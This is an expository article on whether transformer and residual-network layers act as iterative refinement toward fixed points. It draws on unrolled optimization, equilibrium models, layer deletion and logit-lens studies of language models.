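# What unrolled optimization and equilibrium models reveal about transformer layers

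## Residual layers, repeated maps and fixed points

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model, and each layer adds a correction to the vectors it receives. The model predicts the next token from the vectors that leave the last layer.

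Residual layers apply one correction after another to a running state, much as iterative methods in numerical mathematics start from a rough guess and improve it step by step. Researchers have made this resemblance precise in two ways. Unrolled optimization treats the layers as successive steps of an algorithm that minimizes some quantity. Equilibrium models output a state that further layers would not change. Some networks iterate by design because they apply the same layers repeatedly. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the idea that it iterates is a hypothesis about what training has produced.

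### What a block computes

A block is one complete transformer layer. It takes a sequence of vectors and returns a sequence of the same shape. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) writes out its two parts step by step. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens in view and returns a weighted average of their transformed vectors. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, using two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them.

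Neither part replaces the vector it works on. If h is the current state and F(h) is what the block computes from it, the block passes on

h + F(h).

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, trace this form back to the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, through highway networks, whose learned gates set how much of the old state to keep. Residual networks for image recognition have the same form, and their units are also called blocks. The form helps in training because a block that should leave its input unchanged only has to bring F to zero, whereas a layer without the addition would have to learn to copy its input.

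The running state of a transformer is called the residual stream, a name introduced by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. What one block adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do this.

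The residual addition alone does not make a stack of blocks iterative. Any function G(h) can be written as h + F(h), with F(h) = G(h) − h, so a block could in principle replace its input with something unrelated. Depending on its weights, a trained block may improve an estimate already in the stream, which is iterative refinement, or compute new features.

### Where the normalization goes

Blocks also contain layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then applies a learned scale and offset. The original transformer normalizes after the addition (post-norm). Most present models normalize only the copy of the state that enters F (pre-norm):

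post-norm: h → Norm(h + F(h))

pre-norm: h → h + F(Norm(h))

Xiong and colleagues explain why switching from post-norm to pre-norm helped. At the start of training, a post-norm transformer has large gradients near its output, so a normal learning rate destabilizes it and training has to begin with a warm-up of very small steps. On a German-to-English translation task, their post-norm model reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of around 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without. With pre-norm, the gradients are well-behaved from the start, so training can skip the warm-up.

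For anyone who reads layers as iterations, the more important difference is the size of the state. Post-norm brings the vector back to a standard scale after every addition. Under pre-norm the stream keeps growing or shrinking freely until one final normalization after the last block, and its squared length changes at each block by

‖h + F‖² − ‖h‖² = 2 h·F + ‖F‖².

The last term is never negative. Only a correction that points against the current state can offset it, and as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues, a long run of such corrections is unlikely in a high-dimensional space. Suppose the state starts with length 1, and each correction has length 1 and is at right angles to the current state. The first correction turns the state by 45 degrees. After 48 corrections the state has length 7, and the next one turns it by only about 8 degrees. The relative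 change per block can therefore fall steadily in a pre-norm network that is not converging. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this effect, which the developers of the Kimi models call dilution, as a shrinking share for each layer.

A looped transformer applies the same block or group of blocks several times, so no fixed depth limits the number of additions to the state. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* that looped models commonly keep post-norm for this reason, because it stops the state from growing without bound.

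In some recent models, h + F(h) is no longer the exact update. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *mHC*, widened the residual stream into several parallel streams. A matrix mixes the streams at every layer, and its rows and columns each sum to one, so the mixing cannot amplify the state without limit (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026). The language model in *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified version of this scheme. The Kimi developers' alternative, Attention Residuals, replaces the sum with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, with weights that the model computes for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) keeps plain addition only inside groups of four blocks. An account of these models' layers as steps on a single running state would need some adjusting.

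### Different weights, the same weights, or a solver

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, put three designs into one notation. Let x be the input, zₖ the state after k steps, and f one whole step, with its addition and normalization included. An ordinary network has a separate function for each layer:

zₖ₊₁ = fₖ(zₖ; x).

A looped transformer has one function, which may span several blocks, and each complete pass through it is a loop:

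zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ; x).

The x in the brackets stands for input injection, which means that every loop receives the original input again alongside the state. (Most ordinary transformers use x only once, as the starting state.) A deep equilibrium model drops the count of steps altogether. Its output is the state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*; x),

and a numerical solver looks for that state directly.

Bai and colleagues show that a network with the same weights at every layer can still represent any deep network of equal depth, though it needs a linear increase in width. Sharing weights also makes it possible to apply the single map f more times and see where the state ends up. An ordinary network doesn't allow this, because a model with 96 different layers has no 97th layer to apply, and layer 41 may well change a vector that layer 40 leaves unchanged.

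Iteration here means iteration over the depth of the network, as in looping. A language model also iterates along the sequence when it generates text, because it feeds each new token back in as input. Movahedi and colleagues note that chain-of-thought reasoning iterates along the sequence in this way.

### A known solver written out as layers

The clearest case of layers that are steps of an algorithm is older than the transformer. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, started from a problem in image processing: to describe a small image patch X as a combination of a few patterns from a large stock. The patterns are the columns of a matrix W, the dictionary, and the code Z lists how much of each pattern to use. The best code minimizes

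E(Z) = ½‖X − WZ‖² + α‖Z‖₁,

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in Z. The penalty pushes most entries to zero. E is an energy function: it assigns a single number to each state, and each update should lower that number.

A standard solver, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA), starts from Z = 0 and repeats two operations. It takes a gradient step of size 1/L on the reconstruction error, where L exceeds the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. Then it moves every entry of Z towards zero by α/L, and any entry closer to zero than that becomes exactly zero. Collecting the terms gives

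Zₖ₊₁ = shrink(AX + SZₖ), with A = Wᵀ/L and S = I − WᵀW/L.

This has the form of a neural network layer, with a matrix applied to the previous state, a term from the input and a simple nonlinear function. The matrix S makes similar patterns compete. If two patterns are nearly alike, the entry of S that links them is negative, so a large amount of one reduces the amount of the other. This keeps the code from counting the same edge in the image twice.

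ISTA can take many steps, so Gregor and LeCun stopped it after a fixed number, T, and wrote each step as a layer. They then trained A, S and the shrinkage thresholds by backpropagation to bring the output as close as possible to optimal codes that another solver had computed in advance. On patches of 10 by 10 pixels with 100 patterns, their network, LISTA (for "learned ISTA"), had a squared error of 1.50 after one step, 0.98 after three and 0.52 after seven. FISTA, an accelerated ISTA that keeps the prescribed matrices, had an error of 21 after one step. It needed 18 steps to match one step of LISTA, or 35 with 400 patterns.

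LISTA is this fast because it only has to handle inputs that resemble its training data, but Gregor and LeCun acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal code if run for more steps than it had in training. Once A and S are learned rather than derived from the dictionary, the fixed point of the repeated step, if it has one, need not minimize E. So a network can have the same form as an optimizer's steps and get close to the optimizer's answer at its training depth, yet behave quite differently when run for many more steps. This matters for transformers too, because LISTA uses the same S and receives X at every layer, which makes it a small looped network with input injection.

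### Fixed points and when iteration reaches them

A fixed point of f is a state z* that f returns unchanged, so z* = f(z*; x). Applying f repeatedly usually brings the state close to a fixed point without reaching it exactly. The fixed-point error, ‖f(z; x) − z‖, is the size of the change one more application of f would make.

Behaviour near a fixed point depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the state on the next state. For a small deviation,

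f(z; x) − z* ≈ J(z − z*),

and each further loop multiplies the deviation by J again. The spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of J, then separates the cases, which Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, works through for looped models. If it is below 1, small deviations die out and the fixed point is an attractor: nearby trajectories move towards it. If it is above 1, deviations grow in at least one direction, and iteration will practically never arrive even though the fixed point exists. At exactly 1 the linear approximation cannot decide the matter, and any convergence is very slow.

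The Jacobian of a residual block is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of F. The identity term alone leaves deviations from a fixed point unchanged, so for the state to settle, F must counteract them without overshooting so far that they grow.

A contraction satisfies a stronger condition, which holds over the whole space and not only near one state. It brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor c below 1:

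‖f(u; x) − f(v; x)‖ ≤ c‖u − v‖.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and iteration converges to it from any starting state. Labovich observes that this guarantee is useless without input injection, because the input then sets only the starting state, and every input leads to the same output. With injection, the map depends on the input x, so different inputs can have different fixed points.

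A loop can also settle without being a contraction. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) includes a toy loop on eight numbers, with a random matrix, scaled by an adjustable gain, inside a tanh function. The contraction condition guarantees convergence only for gains below 0.117. In simulation, the loop settled at gains up to 0.25 and kept wandering from 0.30 on. The guaranteed range is narrow because the condition assumes the steepest slope of tanh everywhere, while the slope at the fixed point is gentler.

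### The same behaviour in a single number

The one-dimensional map z → az + 1, started from z = 0, can produce the main kinds of long-run behaviour, depending on a. Its Jacobian is a, so its spectral radius is |a|. When a ≠ 1, the fixed point is 1/(1 − a), and each step multiplies the deviation from it by a.

| a | First states | Fixed point | Fixed-point error after 20 steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
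| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | 0.000001 | converges |
| −0.9 | 0, 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 | 0.526 | 0.12 | decaying oscillation |
| −1.1 | 0, 1, −0.1, 1.11, −0.221 | 0.476 | 6.7 | growing oscillation |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 1 | drift |

The two oscillating cases look much alike over the first four or five states, though one ends at rest and the other runs away. A handful of loops may not be enough to tell them apart. For a = −1.1 the equation z = az + 1 still has a perfectly good solution, 1/2.1, and a solver finds it at once, while plain iteration moves away from it. The same weights can therefore give one answer as a deep equilibrium model and none as a loop. Drift at a = 1 corresponds to a residual block whose correction is always the same: each pass adds 1, and no state is at rest. (Values of a above 1 also run away, but in one direction and ever faster.)

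The fixed-point error can be small even when the fixed point is far away. In this map the error equals |1 − a| times the distance to the fixed point, so at a = 0.99 the distance is 100 times the error.

Gradient descent on a quadratic function is a map of exactly this kind. Let the function be ½λz² − bz, a parabola with curvature λ, and let η be the step size. One step gives

z → z − η(λz − b) = (1 − ηλ)z + ηb.

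The factor a is 1 − ηλ, and if ηb = 1 the map is the one in the table. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) derives that the state converges only if ηλ is between 0 and 2. With ηλ = 0.5, the state moves down one side of the valley to the bottom. Above 1, each step crosses to the opposite slope, so the state oscillates. It lands slightly lower each time at 1.9 and higher each time at 2.1. Drift occurs when the curvature λ is zero, which makes the slope straight, with no bottom.

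With many dimensions, the curvature becomes a symmetric matrix. Each of its eigenvectors has its own factor 1 − ηλᵢ, but they all share one step size. For curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which Goh uses as an illustration, the best step size is about 1.98, and the factors are roughly 0.98, 0.80 and −0.98. The error in the steepest direction flips sign at every step, and the errors in the flattest and steepest directions each take about 35 steps to halve.

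Because the curvature matrix is symmetric, these factors are real numbers, and plain gradient descent can oscillate around a minimum only by jumping back and forth across it. A transformer block's Jacobian need not be symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex, in which case the state circles the fixed point as it approaches or leaves it. The toy loop in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* does this at a gain of 0.25: its updates turn well over 90 degrees away from the first one and then back, while shrinking overall. Complex eigenvalues at a fixed point rule out plain gradient descent on an energy function, but they don't rule out every kind of optimization, since gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, can have them too.

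## Residual networks read as repeated estimation

The idea that layers work iteratively began in image recognition. Residual networks appeared in 2015 and soon grew to over a thousand layers. Most researchers then assumed that each layer computes more abstract features than the one before, starting with edges, then shapes, then whole objects. If so, every layer depends on the specific features the previous layer produces.

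### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from trained networks to see how much the layers depend on one another. Their main residual network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Deleting a block meant that the state passed that point unchanged. Deleting any single block made no noticeable difference to the error, except at the few blocks that shrink the image grid, where the error rose modestly. They also tested VGG, a plain network in which each layer replaces its input. With any one of its 15 layers deleted, VGG did no better than guessing.

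Heavier damage made the residual network worse only gradually. Its error rose from about 6% to around 20% with ten blocks missing, and performance dropped severely with twenty missing. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly, although it put late transformations before early ones. (Only blocks whose states had the same shape could change places.)

### Every block as an estimate of the same features

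Greff and colleagues explained these results by rejecting the idea that each block computes a new level of abstraction. A residual network for images consists of a few stages, and the state keeps the same shape within a stage. In their account, the first block of a stage provides a rough estimate of the stage's features, and the later blocks refine that estimate of the same features. Removing a block therefore makes the estimate somewhat less precise, but the next block still receives the kind of input it can handle.

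To make this exact, let aₖ be the value of one feature after block k of a stage, and let A be the unknown value towards which it is converging. Both depend on the input image. The claim is that aₖ is an unbiased estimate of A:

E[aₖ − A] = 0,

where E is the average over images. Subtracting the same equation for block k − 1 removes A and leaves E[aₖ − aₖ₋₁] = 0. In a residual network aₖ = aₖ₋₁ + F, so E[F] = 0: a block's corrections must average out to zero over the data. Greff and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption, especially with batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each feature using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of images.

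The gates of highway networks follow from the same idea. A highway layer computes a new estimate of the feature and mixes it with the old one. If the two errors are independent, the mixture with the smallest variance weights each estimate in proportion to the other's variance. For example, if the old estimate has variance 4 and the new one has variance 1, their weights are 1/5 and 4/5, and the mixture has variance 0.8, lower than either.

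Unbiasedness only requires aₖ and A to have the same mean over the dataset, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. A block could replace a feature with an unrelated one that has the same mean and still be unbiased. Most of the argument therefore depends on how widely the error spreads around zero.

Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 validation images through a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the estimation error after every block. In the first three of the four stages, the mean stayed close to zero and the standard deviation fell from block to block within each stage, which they interpreted as convergence. The fourth stage did not fit this pattern because its three blocks underestimated the final values. Greff and colleagues suspected a weakness in the architecture,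 but this stage could also be doing something other than refining an estimate.

### Approaching the last state, or passing through it

Since A is unknown, the measurement needs a substitute, and Greff and colleagues don't state which one they used. The obvious candidate is the stage's last output. But the distance to that output shrinks along many kinds of path, including some in which the layers don't refine an estimate.

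Suppose each of the six blocks in a stage adds an independent random correction with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean error is then zero after every block. Five corrections remain after the first block, so the standard deviation of the error is √5, or about 2.24. Over the next five blocks it falls to 2, 1.73, 1.41, 1 and finally 0. This random walk passes both parts of the test, although none of its blocks improves an estimate. A state that moves in a straight line at constant speed also gets steadily closer to wherever it stops.

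Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, found that in residual networks that generalize well, the successive states of an image are equally spaced along a straight line. The pattern disappeared when they stopped adding each block's input to its output. They compare such a network to a set of conveyor belts, one for each class, moving at constant speed. An iteration that converges would instead take shorter and shorter steps.

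Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, trained six copies of a 101-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with three stages of 16 blocks each. When they passed the state from an intermediate block straight to the next stage, the error fell smoothly as they chose deeper blocks, as the iterative reading predicts. In a more telling test, they applied the last block of each stage up to 16 more times. The error rose in every stage, though least in the first. They interpret this as the state approaching its final value in a sequence of steps and then moving past it.

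Such a network has not failed, since nobody trained it to keep its estimate steady after block 16, but it lacks the property that makes an iterative method safe to run for longer. Lippl and colleagues added that property by limiting how strongly F may respond to a change in the state. The networks then stayed near their final estimates under repetition, but almost all of them classified less accurately. At least on these tasks, then, ordinary networks did not keep changing merely because training didn't encourage them to settle.

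### Corrections that lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, replaced the unknown target with something measurable. Their yardstick is the loss ℓ, the penalty for a wrong or hesitant classification that training tries to reduce. Let ℓ(h) be the loss that results when the final classifier reads the state h directly. After one more block, it is

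ℓ(hⱼ₊₁) = ℓ(hⱼ + Fⱼ(hⱼ)).

If the correction is small, the loss is nearly linear over the distance it covers, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(hⱼ₊₁) ≈ ℓ(hⱼ) + Fⱼ(hⱼ) · ∇ℓ(hⱼ).

The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The dot product is negative when the correction has a component against that direction. Applying the same expansion to every block from i to the end adds up these contributions:

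ℓ(h_N) ≈ ℓ(hᵢ) + Σⱼ Fⱼ(hⱼ) · ∇ℓ(hⱼ).

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours blocks whose corrections have negative dot products with the gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues define iterative inference as this movement down the loss surface.

The approximation is reliable only when the corrections are small. Take ℓ(h) = ½h² and h = 1, where the gradient is 1. For a correction of −0.1, the predicted drop in loss is 0.1 and the actual drop is 0.095. For a correction of −2, the predicted drop is 2, but the state moves to −1, where the loss is unchanged.

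Even where the approximation is good, it does not imply gradient descent. Any network whose readable answer improves in small steps must have a negative sum of dot products, whereas gradient descent requires every correction to point exactly against the gradient, with a cosine of −1. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured this cosine in four kinds of residual network and found it negative for every block and more negative for later ones. At the last block of a 110-layer network it was around −0.1, an angle of about 96 degrees. The state there has 4,096 entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in size, so the alignment is real. But a correction with a cosine of −0.1 has 99% of its squared length at right angles to the gradient, so most of the movement serves another purpose or none.

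A residual network also differs from an optimizer in that it cannot compute the loss it lowers or the gradient of that loss. Both depend on the correct label, which a researcher computing the cosine has but the network does not. The network's correction depends only on the state, so if a photograph of a cat and one of a dog lead to the same state, they receive the same correction, even though their gradients point in different directions. The corrections lower the loss on average because training has shaped the blocks to produce such corrections. ISTA, by contrast, can compute the gradient it follows at each step because the energy it minimizes does not involve a label.

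### Early blocks, late blocks and twenty extra steps

The iterative reading fits some blocks better than others. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the ratio of each correction's length to the length of the state it changes. In two of their architectures, which have no convolution layers between stages to change the features, the first few blocks made large changes, up to twice the length of the state, and deleting the first block was catastrophic. Later blocks made small changes, and deleting most of them had little effect. They conclude that the early blocks compute new features and the later ones refine them. However, the ratio would also fall if the state grew while the corrections stayed the same size, so a low ratio alone cannot establish refinement. In the two architectures with such convolution layers, the contrast between early and later blocks was milder, probably because those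 layers made many of the changes to the features.

Small corrections matter mostly for images the network is undecided about. Jastrzębski and colleagues called an image borderline if a change of less than 10% in probability would change whether it was classified correctly. The last blocks of the 110-layer network corrected a good share of these images, while overall accuracy barely changed.

They then applied the last block for 20 extra steps. The state exploded without adjustment, so they multiplied the block's output by a scaling factor to keep the state in the region where the network behaves well. Averaged over four runs, accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. There were only about 51 of these images, so the gain is about five images in a test set of 10,000. The loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001 on the training images but rose on the test images. Scaled corrections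 kept pointing slightly downhill on the loss at every extra step, while unscaled ones did so for only two steps.

Lippl and colleagues found overshoot instead, but they repeated the block without scaling it down. With much smaller steps, the state can stay near its starting point for 20 steps without being drawn to a fixed point. The experiment with smaller steps shows that the last block's correction is still of some use when repeated, but it doesn't show that the state converges.

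### The same block many times

If late blocks all do similar work, one set of weights should serve for many of them. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) had already pointed out that a residual network with identical blocks is a recurrent network written out step by step. Their networks with shared weights lost little accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they were fairly shallow. Liao and Poggio also found that sharing batch normalization statistics between steps generally hurt performance, and that using separate statistics for each step restored it.

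Jastrzębski and colleagues used one set of weights for all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage of the 110-layer network. This network classified test images less accurately than an ordinary 38-layer network with a similar number of weights. Its state and gradients exploded before training began. Repetition makes this likely because a block that stretches the state by 20% in some direction will stretch it more than tenfold over 13 passes, whereas 13 different blocks tend to stretch it in different directions.

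They fixed this by giving each step its own normalization statistics and its own learned scale and offset. They started the scale at 0.1 to keep the first corrections small. The test errors on CIFAR-10 were then as follows.

| Network | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, no sharing | about 565,000 | 6.99% |
| 110 layers, shared and repaired | about 570,000 | 6.62% |
| 182 layers, shared and repaired | about 576,000 | 6.97% |
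| 110 layers, no sharing | about 1,734,000 | 6.13% |

Repeating shared blocks brought a small gain for almost no extra weights, but going from 110 to 182 layers erased it. On CIFAR-100, however, the deepest of the three shared networks tested did best. The repair, separate normalization at each step, means that the network no longer applies one fixed map. It also leaves no normalization for steps beyond the last one in training, so there is no definite answer to where the state would end up if the steps continued.

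Shared weights do not guarantee refinement either. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens, with a single block applied 12 times. A wide version reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for 12 separate blocks, but a narrow one fell about ten points behind its counterpart. In the wide model, the neurons they examined responded to simple textures in early steps and to more structured patterns in later ones, so the same weights had different roles as the state changed.

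### The rival reading: many shallow networks

Veit and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their deletions. For two blocks, the output of a residual network is

h₂ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₀ + F₁(h₀)).

If F₂ were linear, F₂(h₀ + F₁(h₀)) would split into F₂(h₀) + F₂(F₁(h₀)). The output would then be a sum over four paths: one through neither block, one through each block alone, and one through both. With 54 blocks there are 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them, while deleting a layer of VGG removes its only path. On this view, a residual network resembles an ensemble, a collection of models that pools their answers and can still work after losing a few members.

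Most paths pass through about 27 of the 54 blocks. But a path's gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with its length, and Veit and colleagues calculated that almost all of the gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. They checked this by retraining the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which excluded the long paths. The error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network. Long paths are therefore unnecessary for training, but the experiment doesn't show what the blocks do to the state when all 54 are running.

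The NIPS 2016 reviews of the paper noted that splitting the output into exponentially many paths is exact only for linear blocks, and that the paper never defines "ensemble". One reviewer suggested a simpler reason for the robustness, that each correction is small compared with the sum of all of them. Jastrzębski and colleagues later found that the blocks whose removal was catastrophic were those that made large corrections, which supports this explanation. If the size of the corrections explains most of the effect, deleting blocks reveals little about what they compute and favours neither reading.

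The two readings differ in whether a block's update depends on the error left by earlier blocks. For example, a state might start at distance 1 from its target and pass through four blocks. In one network, each block halves the remaining distance, while in the other, each block adds a fixed correction of 0.234 regardless of the state.

| Distance from the target | Each block halves it | Each block adds a fixed correction |
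|---|---|---|
| After four blocks | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| With two blocks swapped | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| With one block deleted | 0.125 | 0.297 |
| Last block applied once more | 0.031 | 0.172, past the target |
| Last block applied ten more times | 0.00006 | 2.28, past the target |

Reordering the blocks does not distinguish these networks, and deleting one does so only if we check whether the later blocks make larger corrections to compensate. Veit and colleagues recorded the error rate, which does not show this. Repeating the last block distinguishes the networks clearly, and the networks of Lippl and colleagues behaved more like the right-hand column.

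Another way to test how much blocks depend on each other is to run them in parallel, so that none receives another's correction. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, built a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, against 6.61% for a 110-layer residual network with as many weights. A version with 8 layers and 23 parallel functions had an error of 7.37%, so much of the sequence was unnecessary on this task, but some of it was needed. The mixture of path lengths may also be valuable in itself. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025), in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, found that networks with both short and long paths outperform those with only long ones, even when differences in how easily they train are negligible.

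If residual networks work in stages, blocks should be interchangeable within a stage but not across stages, which the ensemble view does not predict. This is hard to test in residual networks for images because the state changes shape between stages, but in a vision transformer every layer has the same shape. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) divided the layers of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, into phases with similar states. Substituting one layer for another preserved accuracy within a phase but ruined it across phases. They also trained two blocks, each applied repeatedly, to reproduce the states of all 12 layers, and these retained 96% of the original model's accuracy on ImageNet.

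This is good evidence for stages, but weaker evidence for refinement within them. The reused blocks received a signal indicating which layer they were imitating, so they were not quite the same map each time. In smaller experiments, Jacobs and colleagues could imitate untrained transformers even more closely than trained ones, so a network can be easy to rewrite as a loop without having learned to iterate. The states of DINOv2 kept growing in length up to the last layer, and only their directions settled, which dilution could also explain.

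## Whether language model layers refine or recompute

A language model's residual stream has the same shape at every layer, so the output layer, which turns the final state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, can be applied to the state at any depth. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) recounts how the scores obtained this way revived the idea that layers work iteratively.

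### Reading a prediction from every layer

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and its output matrix W to the state hₗ after layer l:

scores = W · Norm(hₗ).

A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Middle layers may store information in directions that the output matrix does not expect, so the tuned lens first applies a correction learned separately for each layer:

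scores = W · Norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ to minimize the KL divergence between the reading and the model's final prediction. The KL divergence is zero when the two probability distributions agree.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. After the first of Pythia-6.9B's 32 layers, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time after the last. Words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so near layer 20. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

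A reading that improves with depth is weaker evidence of refinement than it seems. The last reading is the model's output, and a state can approach its final value without any refinement, as in residual networks. If each of 48 layers adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the cosine between the state after k layers and the final state is √(k/48), which is 0.5 after 12 layers, 0.71 after 24 and 0.87 after 36. Any lens applied to this state would show steady progress.

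The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which makes its early readings hard to interpret. If an early state contained no information about the text, the best reading would be the average of all final predictions, in which common tokens dominate. So an early "guess" may only reflect how little the state contains. Gupta and colleagues tested the lens for bias by training it with a thousandfold weaker signal from the most frequent token, but that token still dominated the early readings. This makes a fault in the lens less likely, but it doesn't show that later layers start from the guess and improve it. In Pythia-6.9B, the final layer's top token differed from about 80% of the layer 1 guesses that were common tokens, and from nearly all of those that were rarer tokens.

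Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment without a lens. They took the state at the answer position of a sentiment question, which calls for "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it in an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D. When they inserted it after a transition partway through the network, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The later layers chose among the options already in the state rather than using the prompt to work out again what kind of answer it needed.

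### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and measured the effect on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Changes at the ends of the network did far more harm. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in the Pythia models, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions after the same swap.

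From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference:

1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Up to about the middle, layers build features of the text, such as facts about the things it mentions.
3. Layers after the middle turn these features into predictions. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common here.
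4. The last few layers sharpen or soften the prediction, largely through neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens.

The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and individual tokens may follow other paths. The logit lens can miss essential work that a layer does before it affects the next-token prediction. In the second stage, for example, the lens shows very little progress, even though classifiers trained on the state can extract places and dates from it with rapidly growing accuracy.

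IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, describes a study in which the state's direction barely changed over the final third of the network. The researchers removed a block of such layers and repaired the damage with light fine-tuning. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that half the layers could be removed this way with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but not on mathematics.

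### Whether late layers respond to earlier errors

Csordás and colleagues also measured whether the remaining layers compensate for a missing one, which accuracy after a deletion does not establish. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B and compared each later layer's correction with the one it made when no layer was skipped. In a network whose blocks each halve the remaining error, skipping one block would double the next block's correction, a change of 100%.

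Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' corrections considerably. Skipping one in the second half had a weak effect on later corrections, although these layers mattered just as much for the output. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so even rare compensation should have been visible. They used only ten mathematics problems for most measurements, but found similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models.

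Dilution may explain part of this result. The state of Llama 3.1 70B grows quickly with depth, and around the middle of the network the layers' corrections become much smaller relative to it. Skipping one correction barely changes the state's direction, so the next layer receives almost the same normalized input as before. Whether or not dilution is the cause, a layer that receives almost the same input cannot be correcting its predecessor's error. Late layers therefore resemble fixed corrections more than feedback, although Lad and colleagues cite studies of "self-repair", in which some components compensate for deleted ones.

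Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Apart from a few layers at the top, the second half of the network had almost no influence on later tokens. The logit lens reading began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth. The first half thus produces results that the model uses at later tokens, while the second half mostly adjusts the prediction for the current token.

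The corrections also change direction at this point. Over much of the first half, they point partly against the current state, removing some of what it contains. From the middle onwards, they point partly along it. A correction along the state mostly lengthens it and turns it little, which is another reason, besides dilution, why small turns in late layers don't necessarily mean convergence.

### Harder problems and deeper models

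If layers carried out successive steps of a calculation, models should use their late layers more on problems with more steps. Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions tuned to follow instructions or to reason at length, and found that all of them underuse their depth.

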